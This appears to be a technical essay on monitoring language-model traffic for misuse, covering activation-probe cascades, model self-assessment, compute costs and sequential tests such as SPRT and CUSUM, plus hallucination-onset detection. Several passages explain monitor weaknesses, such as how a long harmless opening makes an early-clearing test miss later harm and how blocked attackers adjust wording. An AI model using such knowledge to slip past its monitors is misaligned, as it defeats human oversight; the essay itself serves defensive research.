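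The tasks differ considerably from misuse monitoring. GateWatch scored an average of 2.57 points higher than the full readout on tasks where the label depends on what a text mentions, such as spam or sentiment, and 5.58 points lower on tasks where it depends on how statements relate. Many dangerous requests are of the second kind, because a safety question and a recipe can mention the same chemical. Toxicity, the task closest to moderation, had 99 test examples, and GateWatch classified four more of them correctly than the full readout did.

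The evidence on speed is stronger. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 rules at once inside vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and kept 97–98% of normal throughput on one data-centre chip. Plain linear probes reading all layers kept about 95% when the software processed each layer's activations as they were computed instead of storing them. Most of the rules were synthetic copies with different features, which is fair for a test of speed. An operator with hundreds of narrow policies to enforce could give each policy its own rule.

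### Asking the model that held the conversation

When the monitored model finishes an answer, it still has its computations on the entire conversation cached, so if the operator appends an instruction, the model processes only the new tokens. *Prefix Probing* (2025), which detects harmful prompts by appending short test phrases, gives the extra computation as roughly the number of phrases times their length, largely regardless of the conversation's length.

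Anthropic's self-assessment relies on the same saving. In the assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe, Claude gives a priority for human review and states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and, in one sentence, what led to the judgement. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, reports that the instruction and Claude's reply are hidden from the user and don't enter the later conversation. It puts the added computation at under 2% and the output at about ten tokens. Ten tokens are hardly enough for a sentence of explanation as well, so perhaps Claude writes the explanation only for some conversations.

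凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained the skill in two steps. First, Claude learned to imitate example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. The training loss covered only the assessment, so Claude did not learn to reproduce the harmful conversation before it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a valid format, the right verdict and category, and a priority score close to the stronger model's. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, detection of that category hardly fell. Detection depended heavily on model size, rising from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, both at a 1% false positive rate.

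Claude Fable 5's rates at that setting, 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, measure agreement with a stronger classifier, so its true detection rate could be quite different. Suppose there are 120 harmful conversations. The stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, of which 90 are harmful and 10 are mistakes, and self-assessment flags 78 of those 100. If the 78 include all 10 mistakes and self-assessment flags none of the 30 harmful conversations the classifier missed, it detects 68 of 120, or 57%. If the 78 include no mistakes and it flags all 30, it detects 108 of 120, or 90%. Training a model to match a teacher also tends to raise its agreement with classifiers that resemble the teacher, including on cases those classifiers get wrong.

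In a test that 凤凰网 describes, using self-assessment to block attacks reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker learns which wording to change. Anthropic instead records the verdicts without acting on them immediately, groups them by organisation every night, and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to its staff. In one case this uncovered a single customer with more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse.

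Grouping by customer also makes a false positive rate of 1% tolerable. If a harmless customer has 100 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of ten or more flags is less than one in ten million. A customer with 100 harmful conversations would get about 78 flags. In practice, false flags cluster because a customer such as a security company sends similar borderline requests all day, so staff still have to read the flagged conversations.

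### Cost, explanation and place in a cascade

The compute figures below are estimates for a 2,000-token exchange on Gemma 3 27B. The exchange alone takes about 100 trillion operations. The estimates are based on a full sparse readout of every token at one layer and a self-assessment that adds 40 tokens, including both the instruction and the reply.

| Stage | Added operations | What a reviewer can read | Use so far |
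|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, five terms | 14 million | Contributions of unnamed pairs of numbers | Research tests |
| GateWatch rule | 80 million | A short rule over described features | Research and speed tests |
| All 16,384 sparse features | 350 billion | A weighted list of described features | Reported production use of related probes |
| Self-assessment | 2 trillion | Type of harm, priority and a reason | Anthropic, since June 2026 |

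The production use in the third row comes from Goodfire, which in 2025 described deploying sparse-feature probes with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal information. A separate classifier built on Gemma 3 4B would need about 13 trillion operations. Self-assessment takes as much computation as that classifier when a turn adds about 320 tokens, and less when the turn is longer. The written reason from self-assessment is the easiest of the four to read but the hardest to check, because a model's explanation of its verdict may not describe the computation that produced it. A GateWatch rule is harder to read but easier to check.

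A polynomial belongs in the first stage, in place of the linear probe, because it takes so little compute that there is no need to reserve it for uncertain cases. GateWatch rules can also run on all traffic, but each outputs only yes or no. An operator can't lower a threshold to catch more attacks or raise it to fit a budget, as they could with a probe's score, and would have to build a different rule. The rules may be more useful alongside an ordinary probe, to label the kind of content that triggered the alarm for the next stage or a human reviewer.

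Self-assessment could run between the probe and the separate classifier. If it ran on only the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates, it would add about 0.1% to the cost of serving the model, but it would never examine a conversation the probe had cleared. Anthropic instead pays the full 2% to assess every conversation, which is how self-assessment could find misuse that the company's other monitors had missed.

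## Sequential tests on a stream of probe scores

The probe at the front of a cascade produces a new score with every token, and the operator needs a rule for when those scores justify calling the second monitor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare a short running average of the scores with a fixed threshold. Statisticians worked on a closely related problem in the 1940s and 1950s, when factories wanted to judge goods after testing as few items as possible. Their two main tests, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) and the cumulative sum test (CUSUM), add up evidence across observations, and statisticians have proved how quickly any such test can reach a decision.

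### The evidence in a single token

Suppose a probe's score x has one distribution in harmless text and another in harmful text. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single score favours the harmful hypothesis:

s = ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

Here p₁ is the probability density of the score in harmful text and p₀ its density in harmless text. If the scores of different tokens are independent, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the evidence after n tokens is

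S_n = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n

As an example, let scores be normally distributed with a variance of 1, and let their mean be 0 in harmless text and 0.5 in harmful text. This is a weak signal, since a random harmful token outscores a random harmless one only 64% of the time. Dividing one normal density by the other and taking the logarithm gives

s = 0.5 × (x − 0.25)

A token that scores 1.25 therefore adds 0.5 to the total, and one that scores −0.75 subtracts 0.5. On average, a harmful token adds 0.125 and a harmless one subtracts 0.125, so the total drifts up in harmful text and down in harmless text. This change of sign occurs for any two different distributions, and the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* builds its whole treatment on it. The average gain of 0.125 is the information per token, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

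The logit of a probe trained on labelled tokens with the usual cross-entropy loss approaches the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on the share of harmful tokens in the training data. When 10% of the training tokens are harmful, the constant is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, so the operator has to add 2.2 to every logit. Anthropic trained its probe on labels for whole exchanges, using a loss that favours high-scoring positions, so its logits would need recalibrating on labelled tokens before the operator could use them as log-likelihood ratios.

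### Wald's test and its limits

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). After each token, the test compares the running total of log-likelihood ratios with two limits. It raises an alarm if the total reaches the upper limit a, clears the text if the total falls to the lower limit b, and otherwise continues to the next token.

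The limits follow from the error probabilities that the operator will accept. Call the probability of a false alarm α and the probability of a miss β. Whenever the total reaches a, the scores so far are at least e^a times as probable under the harmful hypothesis as under the harmless one. The same must be true of all the alarm-raising sequences taken together. Their combined probability is 1 − β if the text is harmful and α if it is harmless, so

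1 − β ≥ e^a × α

The same argument at the lower limit gives β ≤ e^b × (1 − α). Wald's approximation treats both inequalities as equalities:

a = ln((1 − β)/α)  b = ln(β/(1 − α))

For α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the upper limit is ln 950, or 6.86, and the lower limit is −2.99. The lower limit is closer to zero because the operator in this example tolerates a much higher rate of misses than of false alarms.

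The mean stopping time follows from a result known as Wald's identity, which MIT lecture notes titled *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove. The average total at the moment of stopping equals the average number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. In harmful text, the test stops near 6.86 in 95% of cases and near −2.99 in the rest:

(0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99) / 0.125 ≈ 51 tokens

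On harmless text, almost every run ends at the lower limit, after about 24 tokens on average. A fixed-length test would need 90 tokens to achieve the same error probabilities.

These figures are slightly too low, because the total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. In this example the overshoot averages about 0.3, which adds two or three tokens and makes false alarms about a quarter rarer than intended.

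Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error probabilities at least as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The lecture notes call this "unexpectedly strong", because one might expect a test could decide faster on harmful text by taking longer on harmless text.

The theorem requires that observations be independent and come from the same distribution throughout, and that each hypothesis specify its distribution completely. Tokens of real text depend on one another, which weakens the guarantees. The harmful distribution is also hard to specify completely because attacks vary. If an attack raises the mean score to 0.25 instead of 0.5, the total has no drift in either direction. The test then takes about 82 tokens on average, nearly as many as the fixed-length test, and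 clears about 70% of such attacks. The test is also optimal only in the average number of tokens it takes, so an individual exchange can take much longer than 90 tokens.

### Clearing an exchange too early

The SPRT's most damaging assumption for a monitor is that the distribution never changes, which means that a text is either harmful from its first token or harmless to the end. In the earlier example, a 2,000-token answer turns harmful at token 300. The SPRT needs about 24 tokens to clear harmless text, so by token 300 it has cleared about 999 in 1,000 such answers and stopped testing them. It therefore misses about 99.9% of these answers, although the operator set the miss probability at 5%.

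Moving the lower limit doesn't help much. At −10, the test clears harmless text after about 80 tokens instead of 24, so an attacker only needs to write a slightly longer harmless introduction.

If the operator removed the lower limit, the test would never clear anything, but the total would keep falling by 0.125 per token and would be about −37.5 when the harm began. It would then take about 355 harmful tokens to raise the total to 6.86. A longer innocent opening would lengthen the delay.

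A better remedy is to restart the test from zero each time it clears the text. This limits the deficit to 3 nats, but some delay remains. If harm begins when the total is −2.5, the first 20 harmful tokens, on average, only bring the total back to zero.

### CUSUM

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed restarting the test with the lower limit at zero, so that a deficit can never build up. The result is CUSUM, and it needs one line of arithmetic per token:

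G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + s_t)

The total G starts at 0, and the test raises an alarm when G reaches a limit h. *Change Detection Algorithms* notes that Page chose zero by intuition and that other statisticians later proved the choice optimal.

The table traces ten tokens using the same formula for s. Harm begins at token 6. To keep the table short, the harmful scores are higher than in the example and the limit is only 2.

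| Token | Score x | Evidence s | Plain sum | CUSUM total G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.25 | +0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.25 | +0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.75 | +0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 (alarm) |

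An SPRT with a lower limit of −1 would have cleared this text at token 4. By token 10, CUSUM has raised an alarm, while the plain sum has reached only 0.75. The low score at token 8 delays the CUSUM alarm but doesn't erase the earlier evidence.

The last time the total was at zero also gives an estimate of where the harm began, here just after token 5. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to locate the adversarial part of a prompt. In a cascade, the second stage or a human reviewer could use the estimate to decide which passage to read first.

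CUSUM never clears a text, so given enough tokens it will eventually raise an alarm, whether the text is harmless or harmful. The average run length (the mean number of harmless tokens between false alarms) therefore replaces the false alarm probability, and the detection delay replaces the miss probability.

### How short the delay can be

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules such as CUSUM come as close as possible to the shortest delay when false alarms are very rare. If γ is the average run length and D the information per token, the delay of any test is at least about

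ln γ / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the formula in terms of accumulated evidence. A test that allows one false alarm per γ tokens has to collect about ln γ nats of evidence before it stops, and each harmful token adds D nats on average. In the Gaussian example, with one false alarm per million tokens, the bound is 13.8 / 0.125, or about 110 tokens.

The bound is asymptotic: its ratio to the true value approaches 1 only as γ grows without limit, and at a million tokens it is still noticeably too high. A standard approximation for CUSUM gives a delay of about 86 tokens when h is 11.15, the limit that produces one false alarm per million tokens. Setting h to ln γ, or 13.8, guarantees at least the required run length, but the true run length is then about 14 million tokens and the delay about 107. Setting the limit by measuring false alarms on harmless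 text, instead of using the guarantee, shortens the delay by about 20 tokens.

An operator who wants faster alarms gains more from a better probe than from a looser limit on false alarms. Allowing ten times fewer false alarms adds about 18 tokens to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. A better probe increases D, the information per token. For normal scores, D is half the square of the rise in the mean, so doubling the rise from 0.5 to 1 quadruples D and cuts the bound on the delay from 110 tokens to 28.

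CUSUM also works with a score that is not a true log-likelihood ratio, as long as the score's average is negative on harmless text and positive on harmful text. Subtracting the midpoint between the two means from every score usually ensures this. Itkin proves that the effective information per token is then at most D, and equals D only if the score is a rescaled or shifted log-likelihood ratio. A probe whose logits are all twice too large loses no information, because the operator can double the limit, but no choice of limit can recover the information lost when a probe ranks tokens badly.

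The choice of midpoint matters when an attack is weaker than expected. If harmful text raises the mean score to only 0.25, the CUSUM designed for 0.5 has no upward drift, and its delay grows from 86 tokens to about 550. A CUSUM designed for the weaker attack would take about 300 tokens. The operator can run both, since each stores only one number, but this adds some false alarms.

### Moving averages and CUSUM

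The monitors that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built are closely related to CUSUM. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes rules that raise an alarm when a moving average of the log-likelihood ratio crosses a threshold. In the geometric version, each observation has a fixed fraction of the weight of the one after it, as in Anthropic's moving average. The finite version averages over a window of fixed length, like the 16-token window in Anthropic's training. All these rules emphasize recent scores, so a long harmless opening soon stops affecting the result.

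A moving average and CUSUM differ mainly in how they discount old scores. A moving average discounts them at a fixed rate, whatever the scores are. CUSUM keeps all the evidence since its last return to zero, so its window lengthens as evidence accumulates and shrinks to nothing when the evidence disappears. The table compares the approximate mean delay of three rules on independent normal scores, with each rule's threshold set to allow one false alarm per million harmless tokens.

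| Rule | Mean score rises by 0.5 | Mean score rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, half the weight on the newest token | 20,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 800 tokens | 6 tokens |
| CUSUM designed for a rise of 0.5 | 86 tokens | 8 tokens |

In the first row, the moving average settles around 0.5 in weakly harmful text, but its threshold has to be about 2.7 to keep false alarms rare enough, so it crosses the threshold only after an unusual run of high scores. The CUSUM total keeps growing as long as the harm continues. When each harmful token scores high, little accumulation is needed, and the short moving average is slightly faster. A CUSUM designed for a rise of 3 would need about 3 tokens.

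A short moving average is a sensible choice for a probe that gives high scores to blatant requests, but a poor one for detecting harm that raises every score slightly over a long passage.

A third family of rules raises an alarm only after several consecutive scores cross a threshold, which suppresses isolated errors and permits a lower threshold. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested this on probes, using runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens with the same budget of false alarms. The longer runs flagged more tokens in total but did not make the first alarm earlier, because many of the extra flags came before a run was complete. The result offers little direct evidence about CUSUM, which doesn't require consecutive high scores, but it does show that adding memory to a monitor won't necessarily make it faster.

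Developers can also train the memory. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. At every token, a small recurrent network updates a stored vector using a moving average. The network sets how much weight the new token gets, so it can learn to keep or discard evidence. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text.

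The recurrent memory helped the probe locate harmful passages, but several other designs did about as well on whole sessions. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the recurrent probe raised an alarm in 0.56% and a similar probe without memory in 0.65%, a difference well within the margin of error. One likely reason for the similar results is that the monitored model's attention already combines some of the evidence across tokens, so a single token's score can reflect the whole passage.

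### When an alarm calls the second stage

In a cascade, the operator can set a low limit for the first stage because an alarm there only leads to a closer check. The figures below are for the Gaussian example with harmless exchanges of 2,000 tokens.

| Average run length, tokens | CUSUM limit h | Harmless exchanges escalated | Mean delay, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 7.8 | 5.6% | 59 |
| 200,000 | 9.5 | 1% | 73 |
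| 1,000,000 | 11.2 | 0.2% | 86 |
| 4,000,000 | 12.5 | 0.05% | 97 |

The first row is close to the escalation rate of Anthropic's probe, and the last row is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's complete system flags. If the probe had to refuse exchanges by itself at the lower rate, its alarms would come 38 tokens later. Escalating to a second stage avoids this delay, but the second stage's response time can cancel the gain. If the second stage takes one second and the model generates 80 tokens a second, the user receives 80 more tokens unless the operator pauses the answer.

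The lower limit matters more for short harmful passages. A 50-token passage supplies only 6.25 nats on average. The limit of 7.8 catches roughly half of such passages, and the limit of 12.5 catches about one in ten.

After the second stage clears an exchange, the operator should reset the total to zero and let the probe continue. Treating the clearance as final would bring back the SPRT's weakness, since the monitor would miss any harm that began later. A long session can then trigger several calls to the second stage. With an average run length of 35,000 tokens, a harmless 2,000-token exchange triggers 0.06 calls on average, and a harmless 200,000-token agent session triggers almost six. If each call reads the session from the start, those calls process about 570,000 tokens, nearly three times as many as reading the whole session once. Prompt caching avoids most of this repeated processing.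 The second stage could also start reading where the CUSUM total last returned to zero, but it would then lose the earlier context that exposes a disguised answer.

When the second stage can handle only a fixed number of cases at once, the operator can rank exchanges by their current totals and send the highest ones, instead of sending every exchange whose total passes a fixed limit. Citron, Cohen and Zhao (2025), in *Searching for a Hidden Markov Anomaly over Multiple Processes*, study a harder version of this problem, in which one stream among many is abnormal only some of the time and the observer can look at only a few streams at each step. Their algorithm examines the streams with the highest accumulated evidence. They prove that the algorithm is asymptotically optimal, but only if the observer knows how likely the abnormal stream is to be in its abnormal state at each moment.

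*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off in a working cascade. It used CUSUM to detect runs that were going to fail as an agent worked on 361 desktop-computer tasks. The evidence came from the agent's screenshots, written reasoning and actions, not from activations. When alarms were allowed on 10% of successful runs, CUSUM caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. When they were allowed on 20%, it caught 56%. An alarm based only on the number of tokens used caught 34% and 38% at the same limits.

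In the full cascade, an alarm switched planning to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. This happened on 38 runs, and the number of fully solved tasks rose from 290 to 305, a net gain of 15. The paper's abstract reports that the cascade recovered 23 failures, but 23 is also the gain the paper gives for a version that knew in advance which runs to escalate.

### Sequential tests on hidden activations

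Very little published work applies the SPRT or CUSUM directly to hidden activations. Alfano and colleagues compare seven recent probes, including those for Claude and Gemini, by how they combine information across tokens. The probes' methods include moving averages, attention and recurrent networks. Two of the probes add no memory, and none uses a classical sequential test.

The clearest exception is *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which runs CUSUM on scores from activations, though once per conversation turn instead of once per token. It is meant to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Before the model replies, the system takes an activation from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and compresses it to 69 numbers. A small classifier converts these into a probability of harm, and CUSUM adds up the corresponding logits.

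SafeDream is also a small cascade. A second network runs only when the total is fairly high but still below the limit. It simulates three further turns, eight times with typical attack messages and eight times with harmless ones, which takes less than a tenth of a second. If the attack versions end with much higher totals than the harmless ones, the system raises an alarm early.

On three collections of conversations, SafeDream raised alarms an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model's first harmful answer, and it flagged 6.6% to 8% of harmless conversations. The best competing method, which changes the model's weights, gave 0.31 to 0.55 turns of warning, with fewer false alarms. Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that the simulated turns accounted for most of the early warning, while CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms.

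SafeDream's version of CUSUM subtracts the average logit of harmless conversations from each logit, whereas Page's subtracts the midpoint between the harmless and harmful averages. SafeDream's total therefore has no downward drift in harmless text, and random fluctuations can carry it up to the limit. The same change in the Gaussian example, with h still at 11.15, would cut the average run length from a million tokens to about 550. The effect is smaller in SafeDream because its conversations are short, about nine turns in one of the collections, but it would be severe on a per-token monitor. Yan and colleagues cite the theorem that CUSUM has the shortest possible delay, but that theorem applies to the log-likelihood ratio, which has a negative average in harmless text.

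Other applications of sequential tests to language models do not use activations. *ConSol* (2025) uses the SPRT to decide when a model has sampled enough solutions to the same problem, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* runs CUSUM on the model's uncertainty about each next token. Methods that read activations as text arrives tend to use simpler stopping rules. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), for instance, ends a model's reasoning once a probe's score for the correctness of an intermediate answer passes a threshold, without adding up scores from earlier answers.

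Ordinary probe evaluations can't show how well a sequential test would work. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an agent that had received malicious instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao scored every attempt after the fact and notes that a monitor that stops at its first alarm would need a separate evaluation, because stopping changes what happens next.

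## Measured detection delay: the onset of hallucination

Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* measures how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination and the alarm, a delay most probe evaluations leave out. A hallucination here is a statement by a language model that its sources do not support. Itkin treats the first such statement as a change in the text and compares how soon several detectors, including CUSUM, raise an alarm.

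These detectors use 33 numbers for each token instead of activations. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) lists all 33. Twenty are text statistics, such as whether a word appears in the source document. Seven come from a model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence. The other six are mostly token probabilities and related measures from TinyLlama, a separate small language model run on the text. The two extra models together have about 1.4 billion parameters, so computing the features takes far more computation than running a probe.

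The method can be applied to probes because it needs only a score for each token and a label showing where the problem starts. The measured delays depend on the features, so they do not apply to probes. They probably also underestimate the delay of a live monitor, because some features use text that would not yet exist during generation. One feature gives a word's position as a fraction of the finished text, and the entailment scores for a whole sentence are assigned to every word in it.

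### A text with two states

The test data come from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked the hallucinated words. The test portion has 2,700 texts, of which 943 contain at least one hallucination. The texts average 126 tokens, which are apparently whole words, since the companion paper labels words.

Itkin models each text as switching between a faithful and a hallucinated state, with the chance of a switch depending only on the current state. The next token is hallucinated 0.44% of the time after a faithful token and 90.7% of the time after a hallucinated one. Faithful stretches therefore last about 227 tokens on average and hallucinations about 11.

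CUSUM theory assumes that a change is permanent, but most of these hallucinations are short, with a median length of five tokens according to Itkin. A detector that needs ten tokens of evidence will often still be collecting it when the text becomes accurate again.

To compare the detectors fairly, Itkin joined the clean texts end to end and adjusted each detector's threshold until it raised one false alarm per 100 tokens. The delay is the number of tokens from the first hallucinated token to the alarm.

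| Detector | Mean delay when it catches the onset | Onsets caught, % |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31 |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40 |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 | 30 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24 |

The recurrent network processes text from left to right and keeps a memory of what came before. In the last row, CUSUM adds up the network's logits after subtracting from each the midpoint between the average logits in faithful and hallucinated text. Itkin calls this a learned CUSUM because the network learns the evidence score that the classical test would calculate from known probability distributions.

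Lorden's bound gives a theoretical minimum for the detection delay. Itkin estimates that the 33 features carry about 3.5 nats of information per token, which puts the minimum at ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The learned CUSUM takes about nine times as long. False alarms are too frequent here for the bound to be exact, so 1.3 tokens is a rough reference rather than a strict minimum.

### Counting the misses

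The delays in the table leave out every onset that a detector missed. Itkin also calculates an average over all 943 texts with hallucinations, counting the delay for each miss as the number of tokens left in the text. This raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin writes in the summary that every detector catches under a third of onsets, but the study's table gives 40% for the boosted trees.

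A detector can miss an onset by raising no alarm or by raising one before the hallucination begins. A stricter threshold leaves fewer texts with an early alarm, which explains why the learned CUSUM caught more onsets as Itkin tightened the limit on false alarms. The share caught rose from 19% at one false alarm per 50 tokens to 24% at one per 100 and 32% at one per 200.

The study does not include a comparison with random alarms, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Suppose a text has 130 tokens and its first hallucination starts at token 60. An alarm with a 1% chance of going off at each token stays silent until the onset 55% of the time, and in 51% of those cases it then goes off before the end of the text. It therefore catches 28% of onsets, after an average of 31 tokens. The linear classifier catches 31%, also after 31 tokens, so by this measure it may be no better than chance.

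The learned CUSUM does better than random alarms, but the average delay doesn't show this when it includes misses. In the same example, random alarms with an average delay as short as 11 tokens catch only about 12% of onsets, half the share that the learned CUSUM catches. But if each miss counts as a delay of 70 tokens, the number left in the text, random alarms average 59 tokens, which is within Itkin's range of 56 to 66. These figures depend on the length of the text and the position of the onset.

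Some of the alarms counted as false may also be correct. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second round of annotation found hallucinations in 676 of the corpus's texts where the original annotators had marked none. One of these hallucinations changed "100 people" to "100 passengers", although five of the people were crew.

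### False alarms per token and per document

One false alarm per 100 tokens sounds strict, and Itkin describes it as a 1% false alarm rate. But a harmless text of 120 tokens gives the detector 120 chances to be wrong. If each chance is independent, the share of such texts with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

No operator could use a monitor that interrupts most harmless answers. The next table converts limits per text into limits per token. Its last column shows what the learned score's theoretical delay would be if its evidence were independent from token to token.

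| Harmless 120-token texts flagged | Tokens per false alarm | Theoretical delay, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 2,340 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 11,900 | 12.0 |
| 0.1% | 120,000 | 15.0 |

A limit of 1% per text doubles the delay, to more than twice the median length of a hallucination. The measured delay at the loosest limit was 11.5 tokens instead of 5.9, so the real delays at stricter limits would probably be longer too.

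False alarms in real text tend to cluster, which makes the 70% an overestimate. If a detector's false alarms all fall in a few unusual documents, the other documents have none. Gao gives the general limits. If the probability of a false alarm is p at each of n chances, the probability of at least one can be anywhere from p to n × p, or to 100% if that is smaller. With p = 1% and n = 120, the range is 1% to 100%. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per token how many users a monitor will interrupt, and has to count flagged documents directly.

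### Where the speed comes from

The learned CUSUM raises alarms 19.3 tokens sooner than the linear classifier. Itkin changed one part of the detector at a time to find out why.

| Change | Delay before | Delay after | Tokens saved (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees instead of a linear classifier | 30.8 | 17.9 | 12.9 (8.8 to 17.0) |
| CUSUM added to the trees | 17.9 | 13.4 | 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1) |
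| Recurrent network instead of the trees | 13.4 | 11.5 | 1.9 (−1.0 to 4.7) |

About two-thirds of the gain comes from scoring single tokens better. Unlike a weighted sum, the trees can use combinations of features, such as a word missing from the source in a sentence the source contradicts. Accumulating evidence with CUSUM accounts for under a quarter of the gain. The further reduction from the network's memory of earlier tokens could be due to chance. When Itkin repeated the training with five random starting points, CUSUM cut the delay by 3.4 tokens on average. The network's memory cut it by 0.9, which could again be due to chance.

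Each delay is averaged over only the onsets that the detector caught, and different detectors caught different onsets. The linear classifier's long average delay may partly reflect chance alarms late in a text, so not all of the 12.9 tokens should count as better detection.

CUSUM may help little here because tokens after the first hallucinated one add little evidence. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined the uncertainty of four open models on their own answers in the same corpus. Uncertainty separated the first hallucinated token from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, which is chance level. Once a model has invented a name, it can continue the sentence with low uncertainty. CUSUM works best when every token after the change adds evidence, as might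 happen in a long set of instructions for a weapon.

### The information that the score loses

Itkin measures how much of the features' information the learned score uses. Let Y be the amount that one token adds to the CUSUM total before the total resets at zero. In hallucinated text, Y has a positive average, δ, so a total that starts near zero reaches the limit h after about h/δ tokens. In faithful text, reaching the limit is a rare accident, and the average run length is about e^(ωh). The number ω is the positive solution of

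E₀[e^(ωY)] = 1

where E₀ is the average over faithful text. A larger ω means that raising the limit suppresses false alarms more strongly. For an average run length of γ, the operator has to set h to ln γ / ω, so

delay ≈ ln γ / (ω × δ)

The product ω × δ is the realised information rate. For the recurrent network, ω is 0.95 and δ is 0.82, which gives 0.78 nats per token. The features carry an estimated 3.5 nats, so the score realises about 22% of that.

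Recalibrating the network's confidence cannot recover the rest. Doubling every score doubles δ but halves ω, so their product stays the same. A more flexible recalibration can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, but Itkin found that the best such adjustment raised the rate by only 12%, to 0.87. Recalibration cannot separate a faithful token from a hallucinated one if the network gives both the same score, because it changes equal scores in the same way.

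When scores follow a bell curve, the rate depends on how far apart the two groups are compared with their spread:

ω × δ ≈ 2 × (m/σ)²

Here m is half the gap between the average scores in faithful and hallucinated text, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores in faithful text. Itkin retrained the network with a penalty on σ. This reduced σ, but the gap also shrank, and the delay stayed at about 55 tokens with misses included. It also did not help to add a feature that measured whether the language model contradicted itself when it answered the same question five more times.

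Itkin's explanation is that hallucination changes the spread of the features more than their averages. Differences in the averages account for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. Suppose a feature is usually near 5 in faithful text, but is 1 or 9 equally often in hallucinated text. Its average is the same in both, so adding up its values can't distinguish them. A score could still use the change in spread, for example by squaring each value's distance from 5. CUSUM on a score of this kind caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, though Itkin tested this only on texts from open models.

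The estimate of 3.5 nats is itself uncertain. Itkin calculated it by assuming that every feature follows a bell curve and varies independently of the others. If these assumptions held, a CUSUM built on them should have come close to the floor, but it took about 41 tokens. A method without the bell-curve assumption gives 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Both methods count every token as new evidence, although the entailment scores are identical for all the words in a sentence. The true floor is therefore probably higher, and the score's actual loss may be smaller than the factor of 4.5.

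Consecutive values of the learned score are also dependent, with a correlation of 0.94, which helps explain why the detector takes 11.5 tokens instead of the 5.9 that the formula predicts. The standard correction for dependent data overshoots, predicting 126 tokens, because it describes behavior over periods much longer than these detections.

### Delay in activation probes

Itkin suggests activation probes as one way to get more informative features, but the companion paper gives little reason to expect an improvement on this corpus. Linear probes on the generating models' activations reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57 for single tokens, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for a recurrent network on the 33 features. Adding activations to those features made the results worse.

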